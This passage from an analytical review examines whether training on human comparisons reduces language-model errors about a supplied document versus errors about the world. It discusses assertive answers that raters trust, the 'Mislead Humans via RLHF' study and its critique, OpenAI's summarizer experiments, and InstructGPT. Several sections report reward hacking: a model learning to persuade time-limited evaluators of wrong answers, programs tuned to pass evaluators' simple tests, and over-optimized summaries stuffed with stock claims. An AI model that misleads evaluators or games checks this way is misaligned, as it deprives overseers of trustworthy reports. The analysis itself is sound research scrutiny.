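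According to the researchers, assertive answers also contained more errors of both kinds than answers without a style instruction, even though the workers marked fewer errors in them. The cautious answers had the lowest rate of factual error, which the researchers attributed to their being shorter and making fewer claims.

These comparisons rest on small numbers. If the researchers spread their 300 examples evenly, they checked about 60 for each style, and the rates without an instruction correspond to roughly nine inconsistent outputs and twelve with factual errors. A gap between 33 and 21 per cent could easily be due to chance. The change with tone is larger and appears for both error types, so it is stronger evidence. The researchers also acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased.

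Raters trust assertive answers and also like them. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because good answers seem more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than other models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence about the training method, because the models differed in other ways. If the comparison stage makes answers more assertive, raters will catch fewer errors as training proceeds, whether or not they have a document to check against.

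### A document and three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested evaluators who had the source document but limited time to use it. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave evaluators a passage, a question about it and two possible answers. A language model had chosen one answer and written an argument for it. The evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 English words. At 250 words a minute, a person can read a fifth of that in three minutes. The wrong option was also tempting, because the researchers used the incorrect answer that had received the most votes from earlier readers. However, the 35 evaluators were native English speakers with experience of this kind of reading, and they had passed a trial that screened out people who did badly. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50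 for an incorrect one.

After a supervised stage, the researchers optimized the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against one of two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier reading-comprehension study, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to prompts they write. In a separate experiment, evaluators had ten minutes to judge computer programs. The table covers both reward models and the programming experiment.

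| Task and training reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgements wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

True accuracy hardly improved in any of the three. The results from before the comparison stage show most directly how well people check answers. Evaluators had the passage on the screen, practice and a financial incentive, but they still misjudged more than 40 per cent of the reading answers, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than guessing.

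Some evaluators accepted wrong answers that came with quotations from the passage. One question asked whether the rulers in a story were robots or an alien race. The correct answer was robots, but the model's answer was an alien race both before and after the comparison stage, and both versions quoted selected lines from the passage to support it. Evaluators found the earlier version's quotations unconvincing, but accepted those from the later version because it "provides the evidence needed".

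#### What the time limit changes

Three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct answers, so the passage contained enough information for a reader with more time. The evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, which suggests that they needed longer. But Wen and colleagues did not run an untimed group on the same arguments, and they list the single time limit among the study's limitations. With the fifteen minutes needed to read the whole passage, evaluators would probably have rejected many more wrong answers, though at the same pay per minute each judgement would have cost five times as much. The result therefore applies to hurried raters with long documents, and is weak evidence of how persuasive the model would be to someone who had read the passage.

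The three-minute limit applied only to the people who evaluated the finished models. The people whose judgements were used to train the task-specific reward model were told to do their best without time constraints. The experiment therefore does not show that training on three-minute ratings would produce the same model.

The programming task shows more clearly how simple checks affect training. In a pilot study, evaluators tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple inputs. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. After training, the model made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually looked for, and its wrong programs often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. Easily caught errors became rarer while others remained, even though the task didn't involve anyone's knowledge of the world.

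#### The dispute over the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports from an examination of the code that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage. The language model received only about the first 482 tokens of it. GPT-4o, asked by Chandna and colleagues to assess these shortened passages, judged that about 86 to 88 per cent didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Because the language model usually couldn't know the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could improve little except the argument given for the answer.

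Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they removed the full passages and kept the other changes, the model did little better than chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

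The second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real raters with limited time cannot check every answer against a long article. The critics objected that the original paper never mentioned this. They added that judges in the earlier study, which the experiment was meant to follow, had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

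The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary feedback training teaches models to mislead people. Evaluators could spend three minutes with an article that the reward model never received, so they had information it lacked, and most developers would try to give the language model the text it has to answer questions about. But the evaluators had the whole passage whatever the models received, so the critique doesn't undermine the finding that their error rate was high before the comparison stage. For the programming task, the critics found that about a third of the prompts were missing part of their text, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect.

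The repaired experiment doesn't isolate the value of checking answers either, because the full passage let the reward model assess an answer and also let the language model find the right one. Giving the passage to only one model at a time would show which use mattered more.

### The cost of checking or the presence of a document

Closed-domain errors are cheap to check only in some cases, as these examples illustrate.

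| | Quick to check | Slow to check |
|---|---|---|
| Document supplied | How long the bridge closed, from a three-sentence item | A character's motive, from a 5,000-token story |
| No document | The capital of France | The career of a little-known engineer |

Having a document to check against is not enough for raters to do well on both examples in the top row. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were close to chance on questions like the one about the character's motive. That result and the success of untimed readers with the same kind of passage fit the view that the time and work needed to check an answer matter more. The effort raters make also matters. Hosking and colleagues' workers could have found inconsistencies by rereading the prompt, but missed at least two-thirds of them in answers written without a style instruction.

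None of these experiments compares all four cases with the same raters. A direct test would give raters a fixed time to judge the same claims. Some raters would get the relevant paragraph, some a long document that contains it, and some no source. If the effort of checking determines which errors raters catch, the long document should help much less than the paragraph, and raters with no source should still catch errors about facts they know.

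Feedback training is most likely to reduce closed-domain errors when the source is short and raters have time to read it. For a long report or a book, raters may miss false statements about the document as often as false statements about the world, and training would then reduce neither by much.

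## Summarizers trained on human comparisons

Raters are most likely to catch closed-domain errors when the source document is short, so summarization is a natural first test of the verification-failure account. Between 2019 and 2021, OpenAI researchers trained summarizers on human comparisons in three experiments, using Reddit posts, news articles and novels. Some of the summaries became more accurate. But a summarizer can avoid errors by copying sentences from the source, and the first experiment produced one that mostly copied.

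### A summarizer that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each text, a rater hired through Scale AI saw four summaries and picked the best. The instructions described a good summary as one that accurately states the important points, and a bad one as including information that isn't in the text. The main models were trained using 60,000 of these choices.

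The researchers compared four models on each kind of text: the base model, one that went through only a supervised stage, one that went through only the comparison stage, and one that went through both. The supervised stage used the summaries that came with the texts, which were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts or highlights from the news sites. The researchers read each model's summaries of 30 texts of each kind and counted those that made only statements the text supported. The table shows these counts and a simple measure of copying, the share of summaries that open with the text's first three words.

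| Training | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news | Same opening, Reddit | Same opening, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 1.3% | 10.4% |
| Supervised stage only | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 1.5% | 9.4% |
| Comparison stage only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 28.3% | 77.6% |
| Both stages | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 7.9% | 16.6% |

The models that went straight to the comparison stage made few errors because they wrote little of their own. They copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news, though they chose which sentences to copy. The news model rarely copied article openings that began with a label such as "Winner:", but the base model skipped such openings too, so the news model may not have learned this from the raters.

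Raters preferred these copied summaries to the supervised model's on 97 per cent of Reddit posts and 80 per cent of news articles. They also preferred them to the human-written summaries, on 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. However, the copying model narrowly lost to taking the first three sentences of the text, a method that involves no learning.

Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. The base model sometimes copied, and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced the habit. This doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, so the researchers also suspected that some raters mainly checked whether a summary's sentences appeared in the text, a quick and easy check.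 Nobody observed raters doing this, however, and OpenAI's next experiment found that the human-written summaries had faults of their own.

The results for models that went through the supervised stage fit the second explanation. After that stage, 8 of the 30 Reddit summaries were accurate. If raters had strongly rewarded accuracy itself, the comparison stage should have made accurate summaries much more common, but the count rose only to 11 for Reddit and from 19 to 20 for news. The odds ratios for errors are 0.63 for Reddit and 0.86 for news, compared with about 0.04 and 0.01 for the models that started the comparison stage from the base model. The inaccurate summaries from the supervised models often swapped names or wrongly merged sentences, and these errors are harder for a rater to notice than a sentence that doesn't appear in the text at all.

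This is suggestive at best. A difference of one to three summaries in 30 could easily be chance, and the supervised model may have been unable to produce an accurate summary of some posts, whatever the raters rewarded. The very large improvement over the base model is well established, but it clearly came from copying.

The results also depended on whether raters saw the errors that training produced. In the main runs, raters kept comparing new summaries as the model changed. When the researchers used only comparisons of the base model's outputs, the resulting Reddit summarizer often wrote inaccurate summaries. A reward model trained on comparisons of one model's outputs may not penalize the different mistakes that another model makes.

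### Closer supervision of the raters

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, changed how they worked with raters. They paid by the hour, trained recruits on examples with known answers, kept a shared chat room for questions and dismissed the weakest performers. Raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. The researchers also collected comparisons in large batches, which gave them time to find careless work before training on it. Raters then agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

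The team collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, mostly about relationships, and trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. All the models first went through a supervised stage. No post was longer than 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words, so a person could read one in about a minute and a half. These conditions are close to ideal for catching closed-domain errors.

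Raters preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size, and about 65 per cent for the larger feedback-trained model, even after a correction for its longer summaries.

#### Accuracy apart from overall quality

An overall preference could reflect a clearer style or a better choice of details, so Stiennon and colleagues also had raters score accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality separately, from 1 to 7. For accuracy, a 7 meant no incorrect statements or misleading implications. If the summary added anything the post did not mention, however small, the score could be no higher than 5, and a substantial addition or contradiction lowered it to 4. This scale measures closed-domain error almost exactly as OpenAI later defined it, since it penalizes true additions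 as well as false ones.

The feedback-trained models scored higher than the supervised ones on all four qualities, including accuracy, with the largest gain in coverage. The larger feedback-trained model got full marks for overall quality 45 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the supervised model and 23 per cent for the human-written summaries. These percentages don't measure how often the summaries were accurate or how much errors fell.

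The scores can diverge widely, as they did for one post about an employee with two jobs. She had forgotten to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so that boss gave her no shifts that week.

| Summary | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: she messed up and doesn't know what to do | 7 | 2 |
| Supervised model: the boss scheduled her for the wrong week | 5 | 3 |
| Feedback-trained model: the boss did not schedule her this week | 7 | 5 |
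| Her own summary | 7 | 6 |

The base model got full marks for accuracy by leaving almost everything out. The feedback-trained models' average gain in accuracy is more impressive because they covered more of each post and so had more chances to make mistakes.

The human-written summaries were also an imperfect standard. In another post, a young man worried that the girl he was dating didn't see it as a relationship. His own summary called their feelings "obviously mutual", and it got only 4 for accuracy. He may have known something he left out of the post, but a rater could check the summary only against the post. Stiennon and colleagues found the same problem in the CNN and Daily Mail data, where raters preferred an article's first three sentences to its published highlights. They examined the 20 cases, out of 143, with the strongest preference. The highlights contained information that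 wasn't in the article in 10 of them and left out a key point in 13.

Raters in this experiment noticed and penalized unsupported additions, as the verification-failure account requires. This result also weakens Ziegler and colleagues' suspicion about their own raters, who may have disliked the human-written news summaries partly for good reasons.

Still, a rater who notices an error in a summary may choose it anyway. The researchers listed accuracy third in their instructions, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear, and told raters to give more weight to the qualities nearer the top. In one example they selected to illustrate the difficulty, a woman worried that she would cry while shopping for a wedding dress and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary wrongly described her as having doubts about trying on dresses but covered more of the post. The other was entirely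 accurate but missed the post's main point. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one.

#### What the reward model learned

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether their reward models responded to more than writing quality. They reversed the roles of the people in summaries, which leaves the style intact but makes the facts wrong. The larger reward model scored the original above the altered version about 97 per cent of the time, and the smaller one about 93 per cent. Mixed-up names were a typical mistake of the 2019 summarizers, so these results are good evidence that comparisons can teach a reward model to recognize a closed-domain error that isn't a matter of copying.

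However, the reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model favoured the improved version 63 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for human judges. When a summary is longer because it contains invented detail, this bias would favour the less accurate version.

#### Too much optimization

The researchers also trained a range of summarizers against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the supervised model. With light optimization, raters liked the summaries more. With more optimization, the reward model predicted further improvement but raters liked the summaries less, until higher predicted scores correlated with worse summaries.

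The most heavily optimized model wrote long, garbled complaints that still conveyed the rough gist of each post. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, an unfulfilled wish to learn gymnastics and a colleague who watched Netflix all day each included a complaint that someone was "stubbornly" postponing something. Several summaries also said that someone had rejected a reasonable compromise offer, though it is very unlikely that all of those posts described one. The reward model had apparently given high scores to a stock claim, and the summarizer learned to add it whatever the post was about.

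Stiennon and colleagues did not score accuracy at each level of optimization, so the experiment doesn't show when invented claims became more common. The garbled summaries came from a model with a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, while the final 6.7-billion-parameter model had a divergence of only 14. The final model's gain in accuracy therefore doesn't conflict with the failure under heavy optimization. Raters who can check a document help prevent errors only while the reward model still predicts their judgements.

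### Novels in small pieces

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) reports that labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. For most of the training, the researchers saved this time by not asking raters to judge summaries of whole books.

The system cuts a book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each, and a version of GPT-3 summarizes each passage. The same model then summarizes these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the process repeats until one summary of the book remains, usually after four rounds. The model learned from demonstrations and then from comparisons at individual steps. Raters judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step.

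The guidelines told raters that all information in a summary should faithfully reflect the passage. A rater needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage and a minute and a half to compare two summaries of it. Raters made three comparisons for each passage, so in practice they spent less than two minutes per comparison. Splitting the task reduced the time needed for a check from days to minutes, which let the researchers train on far more judgements than they could have collected otherwise.

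The saving makes some errors harder to catch. Above the first level, the rater checks each summary against the summaries it was made from, without seeing the book. If a passage summary attributes a line to the wrong character, the next summary can repeat the mistake and still be faithful to its input. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which a man asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model, which had only the short passage, summarized it as a marriage proposal. A rater who saw only the passage might make the same mistake.

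Errors accumulate over repeated rounds of summarizing, even if each round introduces few. Suppose each round corrupts 5 per cent of the claims it passes on and repairs none. After four rounds, about 81 per cent (0.95⁴) of the claims in the final summary would be correct, although a rater checking any one round against its input would find only 5 per cent wrong.

#### How accurate the book summaries were

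For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the models had trained on. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries. The labelers had much more information than the raters who had supplied the comparisons, so they could catch errors that the step-by-step checks would have missed.

The largest model did better after reinforcement learning than after the supervised stage alone. More than 5 per cent of the summaries from its best version scored 6 out of 7 for overall quality, and more than 15 per cent scored 5. On average, they were still much worse than the human-written summaries. They also scored much lower than the same system's summaries at any individual step, which the researchers attributed to accumulated errors. A poor choice of events or a lack of coherence would also lower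 the overall score, so the gap doesn't measure false claims alone.

The published examples include separate accuracy scores. The researchers picked them to illustrate particular overall scores, so they can't establish an average.

| Novel and overall score of the feedback-trained summary | Accuracy, human-written | Accuracy, supervised model | Accuracy, feedback-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In an Instant*, 2.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
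| *Transcendent Kingdom*, 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

In the summary of *In an Instant*, a crash kills a character called Mo, who later watches her mother at a wedding. In the novel, the crash kills the narrator, Finn, and Mo is the friend who investigates it. In the summary of *Transcendent Kingdom*, the heroine has a brother named Buzz who dies of an overdose, and her actual brother, Nana, also dies of one. Labelers listed the models' faults roughly in order of frequency and severity, and put confusion between characters first. Wu and colleagues warned against using the system where accuracy matters.

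Some additions came from the model's memory. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* mentioned characters who appear only in the original trilogy. To someone who hadn't read the prequel, these names might make the summary seem more accurate, since they belong to the right fictional world.

Quick checks at every step made training on novels practical, but they did not produce reliable summaries of the whole book. Raters could not easily catch errors already in the text they were checking against. Wu and colleagues thought that letting raters consult the original might have reduced the accumulation of errors, but did not try it because the models had a short context and it would have meant extra work for raters.

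### General models and news

By 2023, researchers could ask a general-purpose model for a summary without training it for that task. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had people evaluate ten such models, which differed in size and training. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning (training a model to follow users' requests) explained the ability to summarize without examples better than size did. People judged the models' summaries to be on par with summaries commissioned for the study from freelance writers.

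This conclusion fits the earlier experiment in which a small feedback-trained summarizer beat a supervised one ten times its size. The conclusion is weaker evidence about closed-domain errors, because summarizing also involves picking the important points and writing clearly. It also provides little evidence about the effect of raters' comparisons, because instruction tuning does not necessarily include a comparison stage.

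OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, the best-known instruction-tuned model from this period, by imitation, using demonstrations written by people and model outputs that labelers had given the highest score. OpenAI offered the model as part of the InstructGPT family, and many researchers assumed it had been trained with reinforcement learning, as the InstructGPT paper describes. OpenAI used reinforcement learning only for the successor, text-davinci-003. Both models also had a different base model from the original GPT-3, one trained on both text and code.

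Raters still had some influence on text-davinci-002, because they chose which model outputs it would imitate. If they rejected summaries with visible errors, the model had fewer such errors to copy. But it never learned directly from the rejected outputs, and no reward model scored its new ones. The difference between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 therefore combines the effects of demonstrations, selected outputs and a different base model, and doesn't measure how much training on human comparisons reduces errors in summaries.

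Zhang and colleagues also found that the summaries supplied with standard datasets were of low quality, which had led earlier studies to underestimate human writers and had made models trained on those summaries perform worse. Stiennon and colleagues' examination of the news highlights is consistent with this. The advantage of feedback training over imitation may come partly from the poor summaries that the supervised models had to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't afford to test this by training a supervised model on good demonstrations that took as much labeler time to collect as the comparisons.

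### Faithfulness through copying

The 2019 copier made very few closed-domain errors, but this did not show that it could describe a document accurately in its own words. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced a way of checking summaries by asking questions about them, found that summarizers that copy sentences are largely faithful and that errors become more frequent as a model rewords and combines more of its source. Training can therefore reduce a summarizer's error rate without making it any better at rewording.

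Copying is much safer than paraphrasing, but it can still produce inaccurate or misleading summaries. Four of the 30 Reddit summaries from the 2019 copying model were inaccurate, and Wu and colleagues' labelers found quotations that misrepresented a character when taken out of context.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed a way to correct faithfulness scores for copying. They plotted how faithful ordinary summarizers are at different levels of abstractiveness, meaning how far a summary departs from the source's wording, so that a new method can be compared with ordinary summarizers at its own level. Suppose that ordinary summarizers are faithful 70 per cent of the time when half their phrases come from the source, and 85 per cent when four-fifths do. A new system that is faithful 85 per cent of the time improves on them if it copies half its phrases,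 but only matches them if it copies four-fifths.

When Ladhak and colleagues applied this test, the standard system and several recent methods for improving faithfulness did not consistently beat the curve. But they also trained a selector to pick the most faithful and abstractive summary of each document. On two datasets, human evaluators found the selected summaries more faithful than the standard system's, even though they contained less copied text.

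After this correction, the gains of Ziegler and colleagues' pure copiers disappear. So does the small improvement in the models that went through both stages, because those models copied more after the comparison stage than before it. The improvement in Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 experiment holds up better. They measured copying by matching pairs of adjacent words in the summary with the same pairs, in the same order, in the source.

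| Model and text | Word pairs copied, supervised | Word pairs copied, feedback-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, Reddit | 49.0% | 53.3% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, Reddit | 48.9% | 46.0% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, news | 59.5% | 64.8% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, news | 56.9% | 51.2% |

The smaller model copied more after the comparison stage, which may explain some of its gain in accuracy. The larger model also became more accurate but copied slightly less, so copying can't easily explain its gain. A full test would need a curve for these models and texts, and copied word pairs are only one measure of abstractiveness. The raters also don't seem to have rewarded copying much. Given two summaries from the larger supervised model, they chose the one with more copying 56 per cent of the time. For pairs from the larger feedback-trained model, they did so 53 per cent of the time,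 which is close to chance.

The other two studies can't settle the matter. Wu and colleagues' published examples don't establish a change in accuracy that could be adjusted for copying. Zhang and colleagues noted that the models' summaries differed from the freelancers' in how much they paraphrased, so comparing their faithfulness would also require adjusting for copying. The best evidence that comparisons reduced closed-domain errors by something other than copying therefore comes from a single 6.7-billion-parameter model, which summarized short posts and was supervised by unusually well-trained raters.

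Copying also complicates the comparison with open-domain errors. A model with a document can copy the document's sentences, which are usually faithful and quick for raters to check, but a model that answers from memory has no equivalent option. Feedback training could therefore reduce closed-domain errors more than open-domain ones by teaching the model to copy, even if raters caught both kinds equally well.

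## InstructGPT: both kinds of error measured by training stage

The summarizers always had a document to work from, so those experiments could not compare errors about a document with errors about the world. OpenAI's 2022 experiments on InstructGPT measured both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and the accompanying announcement give results for the base model, a model that went through only a supervised stage, and the finished assistant. Compared with the supervised model, the finished assistant made more closed-domain errors but gave more true answers about the world. Several details of the experiment weaken the apparent conflict between these results and the verification-failure account.

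### The training and the tests

OpenAI started from GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked the models' outputs, four to nine at a time. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison. It trained a single reward model with 6 billion parameters on the rankings and used it to score the outputs of all three sizes. The reward model predicted the choices of the contractors who supplied its training rankings 72.4 per cent of the time, about as often as those contractors agreed with one another.

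The raters could check for closed-domain errors fairly easily. Summarization prompts averaged 424 tokens, or about 320 words, which takes a little over a minute to read. After reading the source once, a rater could check all the outputs for that prompt against it.

For the comparison stage, OpenAI used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). The resulting models did worse on several standard language tests, so OpenAI trained a second version that also kept learning to predict ordinary web text throughout the stage. "InstructGPT" normally refers to this second version, and "plain PPO" below refers to the first.

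OpenAI measured closed-domain errors on customer prompts for which the output should contain only information from the input. Raters from the same workforce that had supplied the training data marked whether each output contained a hallucination. The measured rates depend on what these raters noticed, so the true rates may be higher.

OpenAI measured errors about the world with TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark for language models that Evans, Lin and Hilton had released in September 2021. Its 817 short-answer questions target imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model picks up because people often repeat them. One question asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. The benchmark's creators chose some of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong.

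TruthfulQA counts an answer as true if it makes no false claim, so "I have no comment" qualifies. A second score counts only answers that are both true and informative. OpenAI had people rate some answers and also scored them automatically with models trained for the purpose.

### Closed-domain errors by stage

Closed-domain errors fell from 41 per cent for GPT-3 to 21 per cent for InstructGPT, which fits the verification-failure account well. But that comparison leaves out the supervised model. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, includes it.

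| | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain outputs with a hallucination | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The announcement gives InstructGPT's closed-domain error rate as 17.2 per cent and the paper gives it as 21 per cent, and neither explains the difference. The announcement's caption says its results are combined across model sizes, but its toxicity figures are identical to the paper's for the largest models alone, so the caption may not apply to every row. By either figure, the supervised model made fewer than half as many closed-domain errors as InstructGPT.

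Demonstrations therefore seem to account for the whole improvement. The odds of a closed-domain error fell by 88 per cent from GPT-3 to the supervised model (odds ratio 0.12), then more than doubled from the supervised model to InstructGPT (odds ratio 2.5 using the announcement's figure, 3.1 using the paper's). Raters still preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the supervised model's 73 per cent of the time, but that figure covers all kinds of prompt, most of which did not involve a supplied document.

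### TruthfulQA by stage

TruthfulQA shows the opposite pattern. The table gives the automatic scores, as percentages, for the 175-billion-parameter models. OpenAI tested them with six example questions and answers, with an instruction to avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and with both.

| Prompt | Result | GPT-3 | Supervised model | Plain PPO | InstructGPT |
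|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | True and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Examples | Not true | 71.6 | 48.5 | 24.5 | 28.8 |
| Instruction | True and informative | 22.6 | 25.7 | 38.2 | 49.4 |
| Instruction | Not true | 43.0 | 33.5 | 12.1 | 18.5 |
| Both | True and informative | 24.2 | 20.6 | 58.8 | 31.5 |
| Both | Not true | 56.2 | 14.8 | 5.6 | 39.0 |

With the examples alone, training on demonstrations barely changed the share of true and informative answers, while the models that also went through the comparison stage did far better. InstructGPT's odds of giving an untrue answer were 0.43 times the supervised model's. If the comparison stage caused both changes, it reduced errors that raters supposedly cannot check and increased errors that they can, the opposite of what the account predicts.

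The supervised model's answers were also often true but uninformative. With the examples alone, about 24 per cent of its answers were of this kind, compared with only 2 per cent of InstructGPT's. Much of the difference between the two models therefore lies in how often they gave a definite answer.

When the examples included the instruction, the supervised model gave untrue answers 15 per cent of the time and InstructGPT 39 per cent. InstructGPT also gave more answers that were both true and informative, but the increase in untrue answers was more than twice as large. Plain PPO did much better than either. Whether InstructGPT made fewer errors about the world than the supervised model therefore depends on the prompt. The web text, as well as the raters' comparisons, affected the answers to these questions.

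#### Automatic scores and human ratings

The automatic scores also overstated the PPO models' gains, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged when they thanked Evans and Lin for pointing this out. When people rated the answers, the PPO models' improvement over GPT-3 was "small but significant". An early version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* listed among its main findings that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The version published at the NeurIPS conference changed this to "more often".

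People rated the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, but its automatic score for true and informative answers was higher with all three prompts. The apparent rise from 27 to 69 per cent between the supervised model and InstructGPT is therefore a poor estimate of how much the comparison stage helped.

The choice of questions could also have exaggerated InstructGPT's advantage. TruthfulQA includes questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, and a different model might do better on those without being more truthful in general. OpenAI checked this by using only the questions that weren't chosen that way. The PPO models' advantage shrank by a couple of percentage points but remained significant.

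### The model that PPO started from

OpenAI trained the supervised model in these tables for 16 passes through the demonstrations. For the comparison stage, it started PPO from a different model, trained for only two passes through the demonstrations with 10 per cent ordinary pretraining text mixed in.

The published results do not include the closed-domain error rate of the actual starting model, and it could easily have been higher than 7.8 per cent. The extra web text and fewer passes through the demonstrations would probably have left it closer to GPT-3's 41 per cent. The comparison stage reduced closed-domain errors if the starting model's rate was 30 per cent, with an odds ratio of about 0.5, but increased them if the rate was 10 per cent. The starting model's TruthfulQA score is also unpublished, and could have been above or below the supervised model's.

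InstructGPT also kept training on web text during the comparison stage, with eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning attempt. Nobody had selected this text for faithfulness to a document. OpenAI warned that including it could make some undesirable behaviours more likely if the text contained them. Some of InstructGPT's closed-domain errors may come from this text rather than from the raters.

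The published results show that a developer who wanted only to minimize closed-domain errors would have done better to stop after the longer supervised training. We can't tell from these results how the raters' comparisons affected those errors.

### Short demonstrations and longer answers

The supervised model may have made few closed-domain errors because its answers were very short, which left little room to add anything. It was trained for 16 epochs on demonstrations that were mostly short themselves. Those for prompts the contractors wrote themselves averaged 38 tokens, or about 28 words, and half had 18 tokens or fewer. Demonstrations for customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens, but there were far fewer of them.

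The raters marked whether an output contained any hallucination, not how many, so longer outputs were more likely to count as errors. Suppose each sentence has a 4 per cent chance of containing something the source does not support. A two-sentence answer would then have an error 7.8 per cent of the time, and a five-sentence answer 18.5 per cent. A change in length alone could produce a gap like the one between the supervised model and InstructGPT.

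OpenAI did not publish how long the models' outputs were on the closed-domain prompts, but there are hints that length mattered. On a separate toxicity test, raters liked the supervised model's continuations least, and the researchers suspected it might be producing very short or degenerate text. The paper also includes five contractor-written prompts, each with the demonstration and InstructGPT's answer, which is longer than the demonstration in four of the five.

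One of these prompts asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The contractor listed nine ingredients. InstructGPT began with a baking time and temperature, then specified eight zucchini, a pound of beef and a quarter cup of ketchup. None of these details was in the recipe. A rater could have confirmed this in seconds, but might still have preferred a list with quantities because it looks more useful in a shop.

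In another example, the task was to find one positive and one negative trend in a passage about unemployment. InstructGPT wrote that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, although the passage reported that the pace of gains had slowed. The contractor's demonstration was short and close to the source, but it gave the previous week's jobless claims as 860,000 instead of 866,000. GPT-3 did far worse, adding several statistics and a quotation from an economist that were not in the passage. OpenAI chose these prompts to show a range of tasks, so they illustrate the kinds of error but not how often they occur.

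### What OpenAI asked the raters to reward

Even a rater who noticed the invented quantities may have had good reason to choose the longer list, because during training OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above all other criteria, including truthfulness. For the final evaluations, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness for most tasks. The raters who measured closed-domain errors therefore applied a different standard from the one used to train the model.

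This could explain the apparent increase in closed-domain errors even if raters did check the answers. They could have caught most of the additions and still preferred the answers that contained them. In the earlier toy model, the detection rate would be high, but a rater who noticed the error would no longer always choose the clean answer.

Even a weak preference among raters for answers with errors could have had a visible effect, because OpenAI set β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, at only 0.02. At the optimum given by the earlier equations, the odds of an error would rise by a factor of 2.5 if clean answers won 49.55 per cent of comparisons instead of half. Real training stops well short of that optimum, and InstructGPT's training also included web text, so the actual preference would have had to be larger. It could still have been too small to notice in any individual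 rater's work.

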